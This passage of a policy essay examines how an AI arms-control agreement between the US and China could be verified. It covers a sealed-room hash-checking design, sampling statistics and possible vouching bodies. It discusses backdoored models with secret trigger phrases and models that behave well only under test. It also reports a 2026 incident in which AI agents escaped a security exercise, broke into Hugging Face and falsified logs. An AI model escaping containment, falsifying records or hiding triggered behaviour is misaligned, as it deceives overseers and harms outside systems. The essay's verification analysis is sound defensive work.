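Scientists from both sides could also try to fool the verifier. Each team could prepare misleading images in secret and give the other team the images' hashes, so that neither could change its tests later. Daley recommends agreeing beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test, having independent groups repeat the work, and stating how uncertain the results are. He points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI changes too quickly for such a long process, so he proposes short cycles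 of testing that could begin unofficially.

However, a team that finds a way to fool the verifier may keep it secret for its own government to use, so a joint test that reports no flaws doesn't show that nobody found one. Cankaya notes that an attacker could practise on a private copy of the equipment. A team has more reason to reveal a flaw if it thinks the other side might also find it, which may be why American scientists described decoupling so openly in 1959.

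### Cankaya's proposal

Naci Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. His paper deals mainly with checking compliance with an agreement about AI. He assumes the worst case, in which each government secretly works with all its own companies, one side to cheat and the other to steal secrets.

Engineers spent years trying to build a warhead-measuring machine that both the host and the inspectors could trust. Cankaya thinks rivals should give up on shared electronics and each use their own computers, so that the only components both have to trust are simple ones such as optical splitters. A splitter can be just two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. It has no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

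The system would work like this:

1. The host groups its AI chips so that everything they send or receive passes through a monitored fibre. A group could be as small as a few hundred chips.
2. A device from the inspecting side, called a network tap, receives a copy of the traffic and computes hashes of it. The tap has no software and cannot interpret what it sees.
3. Only the hashes leave the building. A splitter gives the host a copy, so the host can compute the same hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
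4. The host passes the hashes on through its own relay, which removes any message hidden in the timing or colour of the light. Another splitter shows the tap what the relay sent, so the host cannot change the hashes unnoticed.
5. The host keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it, with a list of what each part is supposed to be.
6. Later, the inspecting side picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choices in through a one-way link.
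7. The host puts the matching traffic into a sealed room inside the data centre. The room contains at least three sets of computers from different supply chains, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting side and one by a third party.
8. Each set checks that the traffic matches the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the answer with the recorded one. It then checks whether the agreement allowed that use.
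9. If all the sets agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides see it.

The host committed to the hashes before it knew which ones the inspecting side would pick, so it cannot alter a record afterwards. If the host can't produce the matching traffic, it fails the check. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, or the computers give different results from one another, someone has to investigate.

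The computers in the sealed room need powerful chips, which are too complicated for even their own side to trust completely. So Cankaya puts a small, simple computer in charge of each set. It gives the powerful chip the inputs but not the answer the host recorded, so a compromised chip cannot copy that answer.

Most of the system exists only as a design, and nobody has tested the full design against a determined attacker. He presents the paper as a draft and invites experts to find mistakes. He wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Monitoring training would be harder than monitoring a finished model, because the chips exchange far more data during training. The system also depends on guards, cameras and inspections to make sure nobody has added another cable.

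### What 300 clean checks prove

The inspecting side can check a random sample of records instead of repeating every calculation. If 1 per cent of the records contain a violation, each check has a 99 per cent chance of picking a record without one. The chance that 300 checks all miss the violations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If 300 checks find nothing, the inspectors can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of the records contain a violation.

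For *n* clean checks, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*:

| Clean random checks | Upper limit on violations, with 95% confidence | Violations that could remain among 10 million records |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |

For a large data centre, the limit hardly depends on the total number of records, so the method takes little work. But it limits only the share of records that are violations, and when there are very many records, even a small share can mean many violations.

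The longer inspectors keep checking, the more likely they are to catch a violation. If one record in 1,000 is a violation and they check 300 a day, they have a 26 per cent chance of catching one on the first day and a 95 per cent chance within ten days. Cankaya relies on this cumulative effect. A government that wants to keep its cheating secret has to avoid being caught in every check.

An honest data centre could look just as suspicious. If one honest calculation in 1,000 fails to repeat because of a technical fault, the same 300 checks have the same 26 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm each day. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and does not solve it. A cheat can go undetected if inspectors excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every mismatch as cheating. He suggests testing the system beforehand to learn which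 faults are common, and agreeing on how an investigation would proceed.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every violation among the items they check. If they recognise only one in ten, 300 clean checks put the upper limit on the violation rate at about 10 per cent instead of 1. The calculation covers only the monitored machines, so it provides no information about a secret data centre elsewhere.

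### What the checks would miss

Repeating a calculation shows that the declared model produced the recorded answer, but not that the model is honest. If someone has trained a model to behave differently when its input contains a secret phrase, every correctly working computer will reproduce that behaviour. Using three sets of computers protects against a bad chip but not against a bad model running on all three.

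Testing is unlikely to find the phrase by chance. Suppose it is a sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10⁴⁰ possibilities, and a computer that tried a billion a second for a century would cover only about 3 × 10¹⁸. Random samples of ordinary records do not help either if the cheat saves the phrase for the one occasion when it matters. Three hundred clean checks show how often a model misbehaves on the kind of material the inspectors sampled, but a cheat can choose different material later.

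A related danger is a model that behaves well only during tests. Cankaya's system offers some protection, because the inspectors choose their samples after the model has done its work, so the model cannot detect beforehand which work they will check. The protection works best for a model in constant use. A verifier that governments consulted only in a crisis would have a short record of real work, so they would have to rely mostly on tests.

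The AI verifier would also be inside the sealed room. Cankaya expects AI systems, which he calls inspector agents, to screen the sampled records for forbidden uses, and he suggests that the room's computers could run only software that both sides had signed. Each government would therefore have to decide whether to approve an inspector agent that might contain a hidden behaviour.

The best protection in his design is that the host keeps the old records. Inspectors can screen them again with newer software, so a cheat has to fool future inspectors as well as present ones. Daley points out that the host has a similar worry, because a rival could use future AI systems to extract secrets from compliance data that seem harmless today. Keeping the records inside the host's building reduces this danger, but the rival would still have the hashes, verdicts and any labels it had received.

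### The candidates

Nobody can yet guarantee that an AI verifier has no hidden behaviour. The people who might vouch for one differ in what they know, what they can see, and what happens to them if they report bad news:

| Candidate | Understands the system? | Sees the weights and records? | Free to report bad news? | Acceptable to a rival government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company scientists | Best of all, for their own models | Yes | Their employer can stop them | Mainly when they admit a fault |
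| Government AI institutes | Well, if they can recruit | If the law or the company allows it | To their own government | As the other side's inspectors |
| Academics in American–Chinese dialogues | Good at methods, less familiar with the newest systems | Rarely | Mostly, but governments control their travel | For designing tests |
| Third-country bodies | Depends on recruitment | Only if both governments consent | If their rules and funding protect them | Potentially the most |
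| Independent evaluators | Well | Whatever the company shows them | Yes, but they may lose access | Less if they all come from the other side |

Company scientists are best placed to know how a model was made. But a rival government would have to assume, as Cankaya does, that a company might lie for its government. A company is therefore much more convincing when it admits that its model has escaped than when it says the model is safe.

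Government institutes have the best precedent. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In agreements between two states, the states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. An American institute would report to Washington and a Chinese institute to Beijing, so the American institute would not have to convince Beijing. The joint test measurements of 1988 worked this way, but a similar arrangement failed at Geneva in 1959.

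Academics could start earliest because they do not need a treaty. Like the scientists at the Pugwash conferences, they could propose ideas without committing any government to them. They could develop ways to test an AI verifier on publicly downloadable models, and publish the results so that both sides could repeat the tests. However, they could not tell which model was running inside a government data centre.

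A third-country body could provide the third set of computers in Cankaya's sealed room and break a tie between the other two. It would need chips that neither rival could have tampered with, and few countries can make their own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found institutional inspectors in 47 per cent of cases in treaties with many members, compared with 5 per cent in treaties between two states. They want a new international inspectorate for AI but acknowledge that pay would be a problem. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

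They also found that states tend not to demand a special inspection of a suspected cheat that a great power protects. This problem would be most severe in an agreement between the United States and China, since each suspect would itself be a great power. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computer activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

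Wan and colleagues give another reason not to expect too much of a neutral body. They scored the strength of each treaty's verification from 0 to 100. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union scored highest, at 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has many members, scored 19. They concluded that the strongest systems came from political symmetry, in which both sides had the same reasons and ability to demand checks. The scores depend on weights they chose themselves, but the gap is large.

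### METR and the Hugging Face incident

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has already done something close to vouching. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software to carry out tasks) escaped from a security exercise at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

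METR published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It is unconfirmed how many of OpenAI's records METR could see, who chose them, or whether OpenAI could object to the text before publication.

The falsified logs also make investigation harder, because anyone who relies on a system's own records has to find out whether the system has altered them. Hugging Face could look for traces of the break-in on its own systems, so OpenAI's records were not the only possible evidence of it. Outsiders would find it much harder to check what the agents had been trying to do.

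METR was more independent than an OpenAI employee. But it regularly tests new models from OpenAI and its competitors, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them, just as Hecker hoped to be invited back to Yongbyon. Redwood Research, another American organisation, published its own report on the same day as METR and OpenAI. This second report is more valuable if Redwood chose its own evidence, but that is unconfirmed.

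The reports did not settle the matter in Washington, where Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether any Chinese institution has examined the evidence. A Chinese official could reasonably see OpenAI, METR and Redwood as three American organisations describing an American accident. The official might believe them when they admit a failure, but would find them much less convincing if they had reported that nothing was wrong.

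### American–Chinese contact since September 2026

American and Chinese officials now talk about AI, though they have not agreed to inspect each other's systems. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American export controls on chips.

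Five days later, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's State Council calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

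On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the two governments have come to the joint testing that an AI verifier would need. No exchange has been confirmed yet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's Global Times gave a more general account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reporting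 that Xi said the countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Whether China has publicly accepted Bessent's wording is unconfirmed.

If both governments keep to this principle, an AI verifier could not start a military response by itself. A president would have to decide whether to believe its verdict, and would probably ask someone who understood the system.

The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. The head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resigned that month over his relationship with a woman whom American security services reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe secrets had been compromised. Similar suspicions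 helped end the nuclear laboratories' exchange in 1999.

On 20 November Trump said that the United States and China could establish safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

Even the incident channel will need people the other side trusts. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thought each would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutes. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital, the American staff would have to persuade Beijing that it was an accident, and Chinese engineers would want to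 see the logs rather than rely on an assurance from Bessent's department.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow. The dialogue could still be useful before any treaty exists. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

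### Personal standing or repeatable checks

Supporters of repeatable checks can argue that trust based on a scientist's personal standing will not work for AI. Hecker could rely on what he had learned about plutonium decades earlier because the metal had not changed. An AI developer may replace its model within months, and a scientist who vouched for the old one would have to assess the new one from scratch. A scientist also cannot judge a model by inspecting it in person and questioning its engineers, who may not know about a hidden behaviour.

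Reputation is also a weak safeguard against a flaw that others may never discover. If a scientist vouches for a model with a secret trigger and nobody ever uses it, she will look as reliable as a colleague who vouched for a sound model. If someone does use the trigger, the damage to her reputation will come too late to prevent the harm.

Repeatable checks can work between hostile governments, and computers can run thousands of them a day. Cryptography may eventually make them less intrusive. An article in Lawfare describes how one side could prove that agreed software had produced a certain result from its private data, without revealing the data. Cankaya would replace the sealed room with such proofs if they became practical.

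One argument for relying on personal standing is that somebody still has to approve the verifier, even though such a proof can show that both sides ran it correctly. Daley argues that no protocol can decide how much risk a government should accept or who should interpret ambiguous evidence. He proposes a panel that could examine sensitive weaknesses in secret and publish its conclusions, including how uncertain they are. He says both sides must trust the panel's members, or its findings will not reassure them.

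He also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. A host that fears spying will release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access, which gives the host even more reason to fear spying. Scientists respected on both sides might interrupt this cycle by explaining which doubts are serious, as the American seismologists tried to do over the 150-kiloton limit. But the Reagan administration was able to ignore them, and a government that wants to reject an AI agreement could do the same.

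Repeatable checks seem the better basis for trust in routine work. They can show more reliably than any individual's word which weights are running and whether a calculation was done correctly. A person's reputation will probably matter more when the system is being set up, when experts report how hard they tried to break it, and when an alarm has several possible explanations.

Neither approach can yet show that a model has no hidden behaviour, so governments would be safer using an AI verifier to find evidence than to deliver a final judgement. If it flags a building in a satellite photograph, analysts from both countries can look at the building. But nobody may notice a building it misses, so each side would also need to search the photographs with its own system.
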